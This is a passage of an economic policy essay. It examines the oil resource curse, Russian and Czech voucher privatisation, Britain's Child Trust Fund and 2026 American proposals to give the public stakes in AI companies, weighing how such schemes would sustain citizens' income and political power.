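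The timing fits, since dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. The ratio is five to one when only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. Andersen and Ross also criticise the study of 53 states for having no comparison group. Most of those states became more democratic over time, but countries without oil became much more so.

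This convincingly answers the claim that there is no effect. Picking a turning point after seeing the data can produce false results, but the nationalisations give an independent reason to expect one, and the finding holds for any turning point between 1982 and 1990. Coincidence is harder to rule out, because after 1980 democracy spread through Latin America and eastern Europe, while much of the world's oil lay in the Middle East, where rulers had other means of staying in power, including foreign military support.

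A later study looked at what happens when the oil starts to run out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. In simplified form, they estimated

Y = α + γ + β + ε

where Y is a country's democracy score in a given year, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the country's usual level and γ is the trend across all 36 countries. The term of interest is β, the difference that goes with being a certain number of years before or after the peak, and ε is everything else.

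Before oil production peaked, countries' democracy scores did not move relative to the trend. Fifteen years after the peak, they had risen by about 0.09 relative to the trend, a large rise given the average score of 0.37. The rise was about 0.13 for countries that peaked after 1980. It seemed larger still for the biggest producers, but that group had only six countries. Government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP within ten years of the peak. Pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive, though these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

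This is consistent with rulers having to listen to people once they need their taxes. But a ruler short of money also finds it harder to pay soldiers and buy off opponents, and the study cannot fully separate these explanations. In either case, people gained power when the government's independent income shrank, whereas income from AI might keep growing.

Researchers still disagree about how general the resource curse is. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reports robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* (Brooks and Kurtz) suggests that the field may have moved further from consensus. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) also finds no consensus on a general curse, but it finds substantial evidence that oil helps existing dictators pay off or repress their opponents.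 This is narrower than the claim that oil destroys democracies, so we can infer less from it about what AI would do to countries that are already democratic.

### Norway was a democracy before it had oil

Norway became fully independent in 1905, and all adults could vote by 1913. It found its first large oilfield in 1969, when it already had honest officials, independent courts and a free press. Voters could therefore decide how to use the oil money, whereas in the Gulf it went to ruling families who did not have to answer to voters.

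Oil companies in Norway pay 78 per cent tax on their profits, and the state also owns stakes in many fields. The state puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad and is now worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, the government may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which was first set at 4 per cent a year and lowered to 3 per cent in 2017. At 3 per cent, that is about $60 billion a year, or nearly $11,000 per person. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from its fund, but Norway puts the money into its general budget. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, therefore class the Norwegian system as close to "universal basic services", meaning free public services in place of cash.

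Norway's sovereign wealth fund covers between a fifth and a quarter of government spending, and taxes cover most of the rest. Norwegians pay 25 per cent on most purchases and more than 45 per cent on the top slice of a high salary. About 80 per cent of people aged 20 to 64 have jobs, and the army conscripts both men and women. The government would soon be in trouble if its citizens stopped working, so it still has the incentives that Drago and Laine expect to disappear. Norway shows that a country can own an enormous fund and remain a democracy, but it has always needed its people's work.

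Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found apparent evidence of an oil curse when they did not account for earlier institutions that favoured democracy. Some of the effect attributed to oil may therefore come from differences in institutions that predate the oil.

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, is a newer case. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and oil now provides more than 37 per cent of government revenue. In 2020 the governing party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. Swenson and Schmoll (2026) argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that much older problems, rather than the resource curse, caused the crisis. Guyana's two main parties have relied on rival ethnic groups since the 1950s, the winner of an election takes nearly all the power, and one of the parties had ruled as a dictatorship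 long before anyone found oil. They are probably right about 2020, since oil production had barely begun. The national budget has more than quadrupled since then, so it is too early to know what effect the money will have.

If institutions matter this much, countries that are stable democracies when AI takes over most work have a better chance than Kuwait had. They would also have an advantage in making the rules early, as Norway did, while the government still needs its voters.

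### Pensioners and other sources of power

Trammell and Ho think the argument about lost leverage may be too fatalistic. Almost every rich country already supports large numbers of people whose work it does not value highly, including poor and disabled people and above all the elderly. Taxpayers sustain this support by enforcing taxes on one another. A rich person who evades tax faces courts and inspectors funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. In principle, the owners of robots could keep enforcing taxes on one another indefinitely, even if they needed nothing from the people they supported.

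Pensioners, though, have advantages that people without work might lack. They vote in large numbers, they paid into the system while they worked, and most workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. People who have been disabled since childhood have fewer of these advantages, and governments are often less generous to them. In the United States, a single person on Supplemental Security Income, a federal programme for disabled and elderly people with little money, loses the payment if she has more than $2,000 in savings. The limit has not risen since 1989. If a government applied a similar rule to everyone who had lost their wages, nobody could build up capital from the payments.

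Trammell and Ho understand why people would want a stronger guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy. Giving citizens their own capital would provide one. Trammell and Ho also consider devices that would let people switch off machines they own, much as strikers withdraw their labour.

Trammell and Patel question whether power has to come from production. It may also come from the ability to destroy things, which AI could spread widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They hope that some system could give ordinary people enough power to demand a say without letting them do catastrophic damage. They compare this to going to the gym, which became the sensible way to keep fit once physical work disappeared. They add that, as long as democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier, because society would no longer need to reward effort and because people regard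 inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

The rebellion in Oman supports the idea that people can win benefits by being dangerous. But the rebels were an organised movement that a government could fight or win over. A single person armed with a virus threatens the neighbours as much as the rich, so most citizens would want the state to take the virus away. Few if any weapons seem both safe for millions of people to hold and able to frighten a government with a robot army.

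### Governments that still need somebody

Even the richest oil state depends on people to run its ports and power stations and to guard its palaces. Some rulers avoid depending on their own citizens for this. Bahrain has long recruited police from Pakistan and other countries, and when mass protests broke out in 2011, Saudi troops arrived to help the government, which crushed the protests. The foreign police had few ties to the protesters, but they still needed pay and could have refused orders. A government with automated forces would not face even these limits.

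Pensioners live among workers whose taxes pay for them and whose strikes can still stop a country. Part of pensioners' political strength may come from those workers, who defend pensions because they want pensions themselves. If so, pensioners would lose some of that strength if everyone else stopped working. But a population in which nearly everyone lived on public payments might defend them more fiercely than any group does now. No country has had such a population, so we can't tell from today's pensions which is more likely.

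The oil states have also had little time to change. Gulf governments have controlled most of their oil income for only about 50 years. Norway's institutions date from before the discovery of oil in 1969, when the state's income came almost entirely from its people's work, and some Norwegians who voted then are still voting.

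## Equal shares for every citizen: voucher privatisation in Russia and the Czech Republic

In the early 1990s, Russia and Czechoslovakia offered their citizens shares in thousands of state companies for a small fee. This is the closest any country has come to universal basic capital on a large scale, since Norway and the Gulf monarchies keep their oil wealth in state hands and share out only some of the proceeds. Within a few years, managers and fund operators controlled many of the companies, and most citizens received little or no income from their shares. Neither country was a fair test of the idea, because both economies were shrinking and neither had a working stock market or courts experienced in shareholder disputes, though universal capital might also be introduced elsewhere during an upheaval.

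### What a Russian voucher could buy

President Boris Yeltsin signed the voucher decree on 14 August 1992. Each citizen could pay 25 roubles, then about 5 cents, for a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and parents collected vouchers for their children. The government valued the property it meant to privatise at 1.4 trillion roubles, according to Gateway to Russia's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago*, and dividing that among 140 million vouchers gives 10,000 roubles each. By the end of January 1993, people had collected almost 97 per cent of the vouchers.

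A Russian could use her voucher to buy shares in her employer, bid with it at a public auction, exchange it for shares in an investment fund, or sell it. It did not carry her name, so anyone who bought it could use it. Most bidders at an auction handed in their vouchers and accepted however many shares the vouchers bought. If a company offered 11,000 shares and received 5,500 vouchers, each voucher bought two shares.

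Most of a company's shares never reached an auction. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), whose ideas had helped to shape the programme, describe in *Privatizing Russia* the concessions that got it past a hostile parliament. In 78 per cent of companies, the workers and managers chose to buy 51 per cent of the shares at 1.7 times their July 1992 book value, a price that high inflation soon made very low. In most of the others, workers got 25 per cent of the shares free, but without voting rights. The first 2,418 companies to hold auctions offered an average of only 21 per cent of their shares. A nurse or a pensioner got the same voucher as a worker at a profitable chocolate factory, but could compete only for the auctioned shares, whereas the worker could also buy the factory's discounted shares.

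### Why people sold cheaply

In the autumn of 1992, a handwritten notice outside a Moscow bread shop offered 1,000 roubles for a voucher. Clarke (1992) reported in *Yeltsin's 'people's capitalism' scheme aids mafia* that exchanges were paying a little over 4,000, but that people had still torn off all the tags with the buyer's phone number. Anyone who sold at that price lost about three quarters of the voucher's market value because they lacked information or a convenient way to reach an exchange.

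The market price of a voucher was erratic. The Moscow Times' *The voucher a compromise that worked* gives 3,950 roubles in March 1993, nearly 50,000 a year later and 20,000 by June 1994, shortly before vouchers expired. Because consumer prices rose about sevenfold between March 1993 and March 1994, a voucher at its peak bought less than twice as much as it had a year earlier.

Many people also needed the money because inflation had wiped out their savings. The encyclopedia article *Privatization in Russia* states that most people sold their vouchers to survive the economic collapse. "Most" may be too strong, since investment funds collected nearly a quarter of the vouchers and many workers used theirs to buy shares in their employers. But a family short of food had little reason to wait for dividends. In mid-1993 a voucher sold for about 10,000 roubles, roughly five days' pay for a factory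 worker.

Selling was not necessarily a mistake. The average company that held an auction had 1,300 employees and sold about 22 per cent of its shares for 5,300 vouchers. At $10 a voucher, that comes to $53,000, which values the whole company at about $240,000, or $185 per employee. American manufacturers were worth about $100,000 per employee. Boycko and colleagues put the Russian figure even lower, at around $100, which made all of Russian industry worth about as much as one large American corporation.

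Outdated factories explain only part of this thousandfold gap. Russian manufacturing wages were about a tenth of Western ones, so one might expect Russian companies to be worth about a tenth as much. Boycko and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of 100 to theft and political interference. Investors apparently expected workers, managers and politicians to take about 99 per cent of a company's value, leaving the rest for outside shareholders. The estimate is crude, because many of these factories might have gone bankrupt in an open market whoever owned them. Still, it suggests that a better-informed public would not have held out for a much higher price, because a share is worth little if its owner cannot make the managers pay her.

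### How Russian managers kept control

Two small surveys in 1993 covered 55 companies in total. Managers and workers together owned an average of 70 per cent of the shares in one survey and 61 per cent in the other. Outsiders owned 14 and 19 per cent, and the state held the rest. Top managers had 17 per cent in the survey that counted them separately, well above the 5 per cent or so that the rules set aside for them. They had bought more shares at the auctions and from their workers, sometimes with loans from the company.

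Managers could also use their workers' votes. They persuaded workers to sign their voting rights over to trusts, or threatened to fire anyone who voted for a challenger. Some rigged the count at shareholders' meetings or threatened their opponents with violence. Others refused to record a purchase in the company's register of shareholders, which left the buyer with no recognised claim. A worker who owned part of her factory could still be as dependent on her boss as before, because he controlled both her wage and her dividend.

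Insiders still owned nearly 60 per cent of the average privatised company in 1996, and outsiders about a third. Managers' share had grown as they bought shares from workers, many of whom were owed wages. The "loans-for-shares" deals of 1995 were separate and involved no vouchers. The government borrowed from a few banks, pledged stakes in some of the most valuable oil and metals companies as collateral, and let the banks take over the shares cheaply when it did not repay. Those deals made several of the best-known oligarchs rich, but insiders had gained control of thousands of less famous companies before the deals began.

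About 500 investment funds gave people another way to own shares. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, the funds gathered 23.2 per cent of all vouchers but held a stake of only roughly 6 per cent in the privatised companies, because insiders had bought so much on special terms. Few of the funds tried to influence managers at first, and some made their money by trading vouchers between cities where prices differed.

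The programme was popular while it lasted. In polls by the privatisation ministry, more than 60 per cent of Russians supported privatisation, and a song called "Wow! Wow! Voucher!" reached number five in the charts. Yeltsin did better in the April 1993 referendum in regions that had privatised more, although those regions may already have been more in favour of reform. Russians received only one voucher, whereas Alaskans get a new dividend every autumn, so Russians who had sold theirs or held a share that paid nothing had little left to defend.

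A World Bank retrospective concedes that a slower programme might have limited insiders' control and protected small shareholders better, but adds that the former Soviet republics that avoided changing ownership did not do well either.

### Czech booklets and bidding rounds

Czechoslovakia began earlier than Russia and set aside a larger part of its companies for the public. Every resident citizen over 18 could buy a booklet of 1,000 investment points for 1,000 crowns, about $35 or a quarter of the average monthly wage. The first wave of bidding, in 1992, offered shares in nearly 1,500 companies with a book value of some 300 billion crowns. About 8.5 million people took part, so each booklet corresponded to about 35,000 crowns of book value. After the country split in January 1993, the Czech Republic held a second wave and Slovakia dropped the method.

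In each round, the government set a price in points for every company's shares, and people placed orders. If a company offered 100,000 shares and received orders for 80,000, everyone got what they ordered and the remaining shares went into the next round at a lower price. If orders came to 300,000, nobody got any shares, people kept their points, and the price went up. When orders exceeded the supply only slightly, individuals got all the shares they ordered and investment funds got fewer than they ordered. The first wave took five rounds.

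The mechanism was fair in principle, but few people could judge what the companies were worth. Old accounts were little help because planners had set the prices in them. By the end of 1991, after months of government advertising, fewer than a million people had registered. According to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*, registration rose sharply in January, when a private company, Harvard Capital and Consulting, promised to buy back its investors' shares for 10,000 crowns, about ten times the price of the booklet, and other funds made similar offers. People could easily understand these offers without knowing how to value a company. Harvard Capital's founder, Viktor Kožený, had studied at Harvard, but the university was not involved.

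By the end of the first wave, 264 funds had registered, and *Investment Privatization* reports that they had attracted 72 per cent of the points. By 1996, funds owned nearly 70 per cent of Czech shares, and about 15 of them held two thirds of all the shares on the Prague exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996). Millions of people had become owners, but a few dozen fund managers held the power to vote their shares. Domestic banks had set up many of the largest funds, so a bank could lend to a company and also manage the fund that was supposed to supervise that company as a shareholder. The state still owned large stakes in the main banks.

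### Tunnelling

The Czechs called what followed *tunelování*, or "tunnelling". The people in control of a company or fund took its assets and left the other shareholders with an empty shell. They might sell its buildings cheaply to a firm they owned, buy supplies from that firm at inflated prices, or lend the firm money that it never repaid.

The way fund managers were paid gave them a reason to divert money from companies in which their funds held shares. Suppose a manager receives 2 per cent of the fund's value each year, and the fund owns 20 per cent of a factory. If he raises the factory's value by 10 million crowns, the fund gains 2 million and his annual fee rises by 40,000. If he instead gets the factory to sell goods to his own trading company for 10 million crowns less than they are worth, he gains 10 million at once and loses only 40,000 a year in fees. He therefore makes far more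 by diverting the money than by managing honestly, unless someone is likely to catch him.

Small shareholders had little chance of catching anyone who took money from a fund. The Czech Republic had no independent securities regulator until 1998, and much trading happened off the exchange at prices outsiders could not see. An investor usually could not make a fund redeem her shares, so she had to find a buyer, who would offer much less than her part of the fund's assets was worth on paper. If a manager takes 50 million crowns from a fund with 100,000 investors, each loses 500 crowns, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

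Kožený left the country in the mid-1990s. In 2010, a Prague court convicted him in his absence of defrauding the Harvard funds' shareholders and sentenced him to ten years in prison. Researchers disagree about how common such fraud was, and many funds had honest managers, but returns were generally poor. A World Bank note, *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization*, found that Russian and Czech funds had paid extremely low dividends. Either they had failed to make their companies more valuable or they had withheld the gains from investors. Pistor and Spicer (1996), in *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization and Beyond*, found that most funds in the two countries had not become viable financial businesses. Many had closed, and others had turned into holding companies, which exist to control firms and have less reason to pay small investors.

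The Prague share index, which started at 1,000 in April 1994, fell to less than a third of that by October 1998. A recession and that summer's Russian financial crisis account for some of the fall. Studies of the companies have generally found clear improvements under foreign owners and much weaker ones under domestic owners.

David Ellerman, an economist who worked at the World Bank, foresaw much of this. In *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds*, Ellerman (2017) recalls that combining vouchers with funds was the Bank's official policy for most of the 1990s and that few people inside it openly dissented. The funds were meant to supervise company managers, which large numbers of scattered shareholders cannot do, but the funds' own investors were too scattered to supervise the fund managers.

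### Whether people should be able to sell their capital

Growiec and colleagues argue that under universal basic capital, people should not be able to transfer their holdings or accumulate those of others, because the scheme would then do little to reduce inequality. Even a low rate of sales would undo an equal start. If one holder in 20 sold up each year and never bought back, only 36 per cent would still own anything after 20 years. The sellers would mostly be people who had fallen ill or lost their jobs, and the buyers people who could afford to wait. Russia's experience supports this argument. So does that of the Osage, who lost most of the land they were able to sell but kept their minerals, which they could not sell.

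A ban on sales would have helped the Czechs much less. Those who left their points with a fund and never sold their shares could still lose most of the value, because someone else controlled the assets. A ban could even help a dishonest manager, because investors could not sell and leave. Holdings that people cannot sell therefore need stronger protection than ordinary shares, with independent auditors, a regulator that can dismiss managers, and a way for many small owners to sue together.

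There is also a case for letting people sell their shares. Meade valued property because its owner could live on it for a time while standing up to an employer. A woman who wants to leave a violent husband may need a deposit and three months' rent by next week, and a share she can neither sell nor borrow against won't cover them. The income from it helps, but she has no more control over the underlying capital than an Alaskan has over the Permanent Fund. Officials who forbid her to sell also assume that they know her needs better than she does, as the guardians of the Osage claimed to.

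Boycko and colleagues favoured saleable vouchers for a different reason. Investors could collect enough of them to buy a large block of shares, and only someone with a large block has both the motive and the votes to challenge a bad manager. At ZIL, a Moscow truck maker with more than 100,000 employees, seven large investors bought 28 per cent of the company, out of the 30 per cent on offer. Its director then asked Yeltsin to let the government keep a veto over major decisions. But a large shareholder who wins control can also rob the small ones, and he has no reason to care whether wealth is distributed equally.

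Growiec and colleagues mention an older design that lies between these positions, the economist John Roemer's version of market socialism. Every adult receives coupons that can buy shares in companies or mutual funds. People can exchange one company's shares for another's at coupon prices, but they cannot sell them for money, and their holdings return to the state when they die. Everyone could see from a fall in a company's coupon price that its managers were doing badly, yet the rich could not buy out the poor. People who needed cash could still get it by moving their holdings into companies that sold off their machines and paid out the proceeds as dividends, so the state would have to restrict such payouts.

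A public buyer would be simpler. The government could let people sell part of their holding to a common fund at a published price, and buy it back later on the same terms. The Muscovites who accepted 1,000 roubles outside the bread shop would then have received about four times as much, and their shares would not have ended up with speculators or factory managers. People could still sell too much, so the scheme might limit them to selling, say, a fifth of their holding in any five years. This would keep ownership fairly equal while letting people turn some of their holding into cash. No country has tried it for a whole population, and the government would find it hard to set a price for private companies whose shares are rarely traded.

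### Britain's locked accounts

Britain's Child Trust Fund gave children money that nobody could withdraw until the child turned 18, after which she could spend it as she liked. The government launched it in 2005 for children born between September 2002 and the start of January 2011. It normally paid £250 into each child's account, or more if the family was poor, and relatives could add money. The state paid £2.0 billion into about 6.3 million accounts, according to a UK Parliament committee.

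The lock worked, but many owners have not claimed their money. By April 2026, some 3.78 million accounts had matured, and 827,000 of them, more than a fifth, remained unclaimed, according to *How to find a Child Trust Fund* (Yurday, 2026). They held an average of £2,310 each, or about £1.9 billion in total. Some owners are slow to claim. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023) reports that in April 2021, when the oldest owners were 18, 175,000 had claimed and 145,000 had not. Others may have deliberately left the money invested.

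Accounts that the tax authority opened because parents had not done so make up 28 per cent of all accounts but 61 per cent of the unclaimed ones, according to Which?, a consumer organisation. If the same proportions hold among matured accounts, nearly half of the owners of state-opened accounts have not claimed them, compared with about one in eight of the others. Automatic enrolment gave every child an asset, but a young adult who doesn't know about it can't use it to refuse a bad job or pay a deposit.

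Other owners know about the money but cannot get it. Between 63,000 and 126,000 young adults lack the mental capacity to make financial decisions, and their families have had to go through a slow and often costly court process to get access. In November 2026, the government announced a law to let parents and carers apply directly to the account provider, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Child Trust Fund injustice to end under Government plans* (2026).

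British savers had a regulator and working courts, so they did not suffer the looting that Czech investors did, but intermediaries still took a good part of the money. Providers may charge up to 1.5 per cent a year on the standard type of account. Over 18 years, the maximum charge leaves a deposit worth about 24 per cent less than it would have been without charges. The National Audit Office estimates that providers' charges could total £100 million a year. Some firms have also charged young people, in some cases £400, to find their accounts, although the government's search tool is free.

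A new government cut the payments in 2010 and ended them for children born from January 2011, but it left the money already in the accounts. Newer schemes, such as America's Trump Accounts for children or proposed public shares in AI companies, would also need a source of capital for people not yet born. The British sums were also far too small to replace a wage. An account with £2,310 would pay about £460 a year even at a return of 20 per cent, and a household with no other savings would spend it all within a few months.

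## American proposals of 2026 for a public share in AI companies

Several American plans would give the public part of the companies that build AI, whose value has been rising fast, whereas voucher privatisation gave Russians and Czechs shares in ageing state factories. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a federal fund to take half of every large AI company. OpenAI has proposed a national fund that would pay its returns to citizens, and President Trump has reportedly considered paying Americans out of stakes in AI companies. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a fund of its own. Only the Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, already give ordinary people shares, by putting $1,000 into the stock market for each American baby whose parents apply.

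| Plan | Who owns the shares | Who votes them | Who gets the money | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A federal fund | Seven commissioners | The American public, in cash and services | Congress |
| OpenAI's proposal | A public fund | Not specified | Citizens | Not specified, presumably Congress |
| Anthropic's pledge | A subsidiary of Anthropic | Probably nobody | Recipients Anthropic chooses | Anthropic |
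| Trump Accounts | The child, through an index fund | The fund's managers | The child, from age 18 | Congress, for future deposits |

People with savings can already buy shares in some AI companies on the stock market. SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI business, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. If the claims processor from the Ohio hospital had spent her whole $8,000 on Anthropic shares at the second day's closing price of $88.91, she would own 89 of roughly 18 billion shares.

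### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. A summary of the bill describes a one-time tax, paid in shares, on any company that takes in at least $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. The company would have 90 days to hand over half of its equity. A company with 100 million shares could do this most simply by issuing another 100 million to the fund, which would halve each existing share's claim on the company. Companies with other businesses would also have 90 days to split off their AI operations, which is very little time for a company like Google that uses AI in nearly everything it sells.

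AI companies that reached the $200 million sales threshold later would also owe the tax. British landowners fell behind partly because owning farmland gave them no claim on new factories, whereas this rule would automatically give the public a claim on new AI companies. But a company that went from $199 million to $200 million in AI sales would go from owing nothing to losing half its equity, so founders would have a strong reason to stay small or split their companies up.

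Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Their job would be to vote the fund's shares against company plans that would harm Americans and for those that would benefit them.

At some companies the commission would have fewer votes than its stake suggests. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share with no claim on profits but 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026). If they kept that share, half of the ordinary voting shares would give the commission about 25 per cent of the votes. Those votes would help elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects the other four (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), although the founders and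 employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The bill calls for equity in exact proportion to what exists, so a court might have to decide what half of the co-founders' single share means.

The fund would pay 5 per cent of its market value to the Treasury each year, for cash payments and for services such as health care and housing. Fast-growing AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund would have to raise most of this money by selling shares. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, a 50 per cent stake would shrink to 18 per cent after 20 years, gradually reducing the public's control over the companies.

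Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Congress has not passed it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it.

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit humanity. His bill treats AI as a public resource like oil under public land, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year*. The comparison is imperfect because Alaska owned its oil before anyone pumped it, whereas many of the books and songs used to train AI models belong to particular authors, who could fairly ask for royalties of their own. Oil is also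 used up when it is burned, unlike a book used for training. But someone who thinks AI companies owe nothing for their training data could still want the public to own part of them, because wages may stop supporting people.

### Offers from OpenAI and the White House

OpenAI published its own plan in April in a paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Its Public Wealth Fund would hold a diversified mix of long-term assets, chosen to gain from the growth of AI companies and of businesses that adopt AI. The fund could pay its returns to citizens, including those who own no investments. The paper leaves the financing to be worked out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). This is a large omission because, at a 4 per cent return, a fund would need $8.5 trillion to pay 340 million people $1,000 a year each. If the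 government borrowed that money, interest would use up most of the return, and if it taxed capital instead, the plan would start to resemble Sanders's.

OpenAI has also reportedly offered up to 5 per cent of its shares as a public stake. A gift of shares would avoid the financing problem, but 5 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion comes to only about $147 per American. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked to lawmakers of both parties about sharing equity in AI companies. No one could judge such an offer until OpenAI and the government settled who would vote the shares, whether citizens would receive cash, and what OpenAI would get in return.

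In June 2026, Gizmodo wrote that Trump was reportedly weighing direct payments to Americans through an agreement with AI companies such as OpenAI on equity stakes. That report is second-hand and gives no terms, so the federal government's stake in the chip maker Intel is a better guide to what such a deal might look like. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10 per cent of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of it grants already promised to the company, and Trump said he would make more deals of this kind. The government owns the shares and has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Citizens receive nothing directly, and a later administration could probably sell the shares without asking them.

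### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. As of late October, Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline.

The rule for adding shares can be read in two ways, which give different results for a company that grows to ten times its baseline value. If each step is a 50 per cent rise over the previous one, the company passes five steps and the fund could hold 15 per cent. If each step is half the baseline value, the company passes 18 steps and the fund could hold 41 per cent. Under either reading, the board could decline to add any shares.

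The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it would hold shares in its own parent. Delaware law generally prevents a company from voting its own shares through subsidiaries it controls. The fund therefore probably could not vote its shares, and the public would gain no say in the company.

Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations", and mentions workers harmed by AI as one concern. It has not promised a payment to every American. As an LLC, the fund would not have to pay out money on a schedule, because it would be exempt from the 5 per cent spending rule for charitable foundations. It would also have to disclose less, but it could pay individuals in ways a charity can't. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was "more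 of an intention to do things in the future".

Anthropic expects roughly 20 per cent of its shares to go to the public good. That total includes the 5 per cent as well as pledges by employees and by the co-founders, who have promised to give away 80 per cent of their own equity. Individual donors would choose where much of the money went.

### Trump Accounts

American citizens born from 2025 to 2028 qualify for a $1,000 federal deposit if their parents ask for it. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year for each child. The money goes into funds that track an index of mainly American shares. The law caps the funds' yearly fees at 0.1 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for a standard British Child Trust Fund. The child can't withdraw anything until the year she turns 18. After that, the account follows the rules for retirement savings, with a tax penalty on most early withdrawals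 but exceptions for college and a first home.

At a 5 per cent return, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by the time the child turned 18. If her parents also put in $5,000 every year, she would have about $143,000, nearly 60 times as much. At a 20 per cent return, she could live frugally on the account for good if her parents had contributed, but without their contributions she would have about $27,000 and would spend it in about two years. The accounts give every eligible child some property, as Meade wanted, but they are far more valuable to children whose parents can afford to save.

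The child owns her account, and no company or commission can decide to pay her less in a given year. Congress could let the federal deposits lapse for children born after 2028 without taking the money already in the accounts, as Britain did when it ended payments into the Child Trust Fund. The child has no practical say in what the companies do, because the index fund's managers vote the shares.

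### What a public stake would pay

The fund in Sanders's bill would be worth an estimated $7 trillion at June's prices and could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The estimate implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion altogether, presumably because the bill covers chips and data centres as well as AI models. The arithmetic for 340 million people is

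$7 trillion ÷ 340 million ≈ $20,600 each

5% × $20,600 ≈ $1,030 a year

Nobody could receive the full $1,030 in cash if the Treasury spent part of the money on health care or housing.

Anthropic's pledge is much smaller. Investors valued the company at $965 billion earlier in 2026, and 5 per cent of that is about $142 per American, or $7 a year at a 5 per cent payout. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the company's stock market debut. At that valuation, the stake is worth $75 billion, which is $221 per American, or $11 a year. These sums only show scale, since Anthropic doesn't plan to divide the money among all Americans.

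The next table shows how much each stake would have to grow to pay everyone a living. It uses both the $15,000 a year from the earlier discussion of savings and the claims processor's $48,000 salary.

| Yearly payment per person | Value of fund needed | Growth from $7 trillion | Growth from $75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,030 | $7 trillion | None | 93-fold |
| $15,000 | $102 trillion | 15-fold | 1,360-fold |
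| $48,000 | $326 trillion | 47-fold | 4,350-fold |

Children would be paid too, so a family of four could live on less than $15,000 per person. Even so, a 5 per cent stake could not replace wages for the whole country. For that stake to pay everyone $15,000, the companies would have to be worth about $2,000 trillion, more than 15 times what the world produces in a year.

A public fund that owned half of the AI industry might eventually pay enough. If AI shares rose by 20 per cent a year and the fund sold 5 per cent of its holding each year, its value would grow by 14 per cent a year and the payment would reach $15,000 a year in a little over 20 years. If shares rose by only 10 per cent a year, it would take about 61 years. Even in the faster case, someone who lost her job five years after the fund began would get only about $2,000 a year. A public stake could become a good income for people's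 children, but taxes would need to supplement it for the first decade or two.

### From charity to an off switch

Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing the gains from AI by how much control over capital they give citizens. Philanthropy gives them none. A basic income gives them a little, since they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund gives them more, because the state can also vote as a shareholder. The state also keeps receiving its part of the profits if a company moves abroad, whereas investors may escape a tax on capital by building elsewhere. Universal basic capital gives citizens still more control, because they hold the shares and can vote them themselves.

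The last step adds a "kill switch", a device that would let each citizen direct, shut down or even destroy a valuable machine she owned. Trammell and Ho accept that this could be extremely dangerous if done badly, and they use it mainly to show how far control could go. Like strikers, the owners would lose income while the machines were off. They would also have to act in large numbers, since a company could easily replace a few idle robots. A hacker who broke into the switches could stop hospitals and power stations as well as factories.

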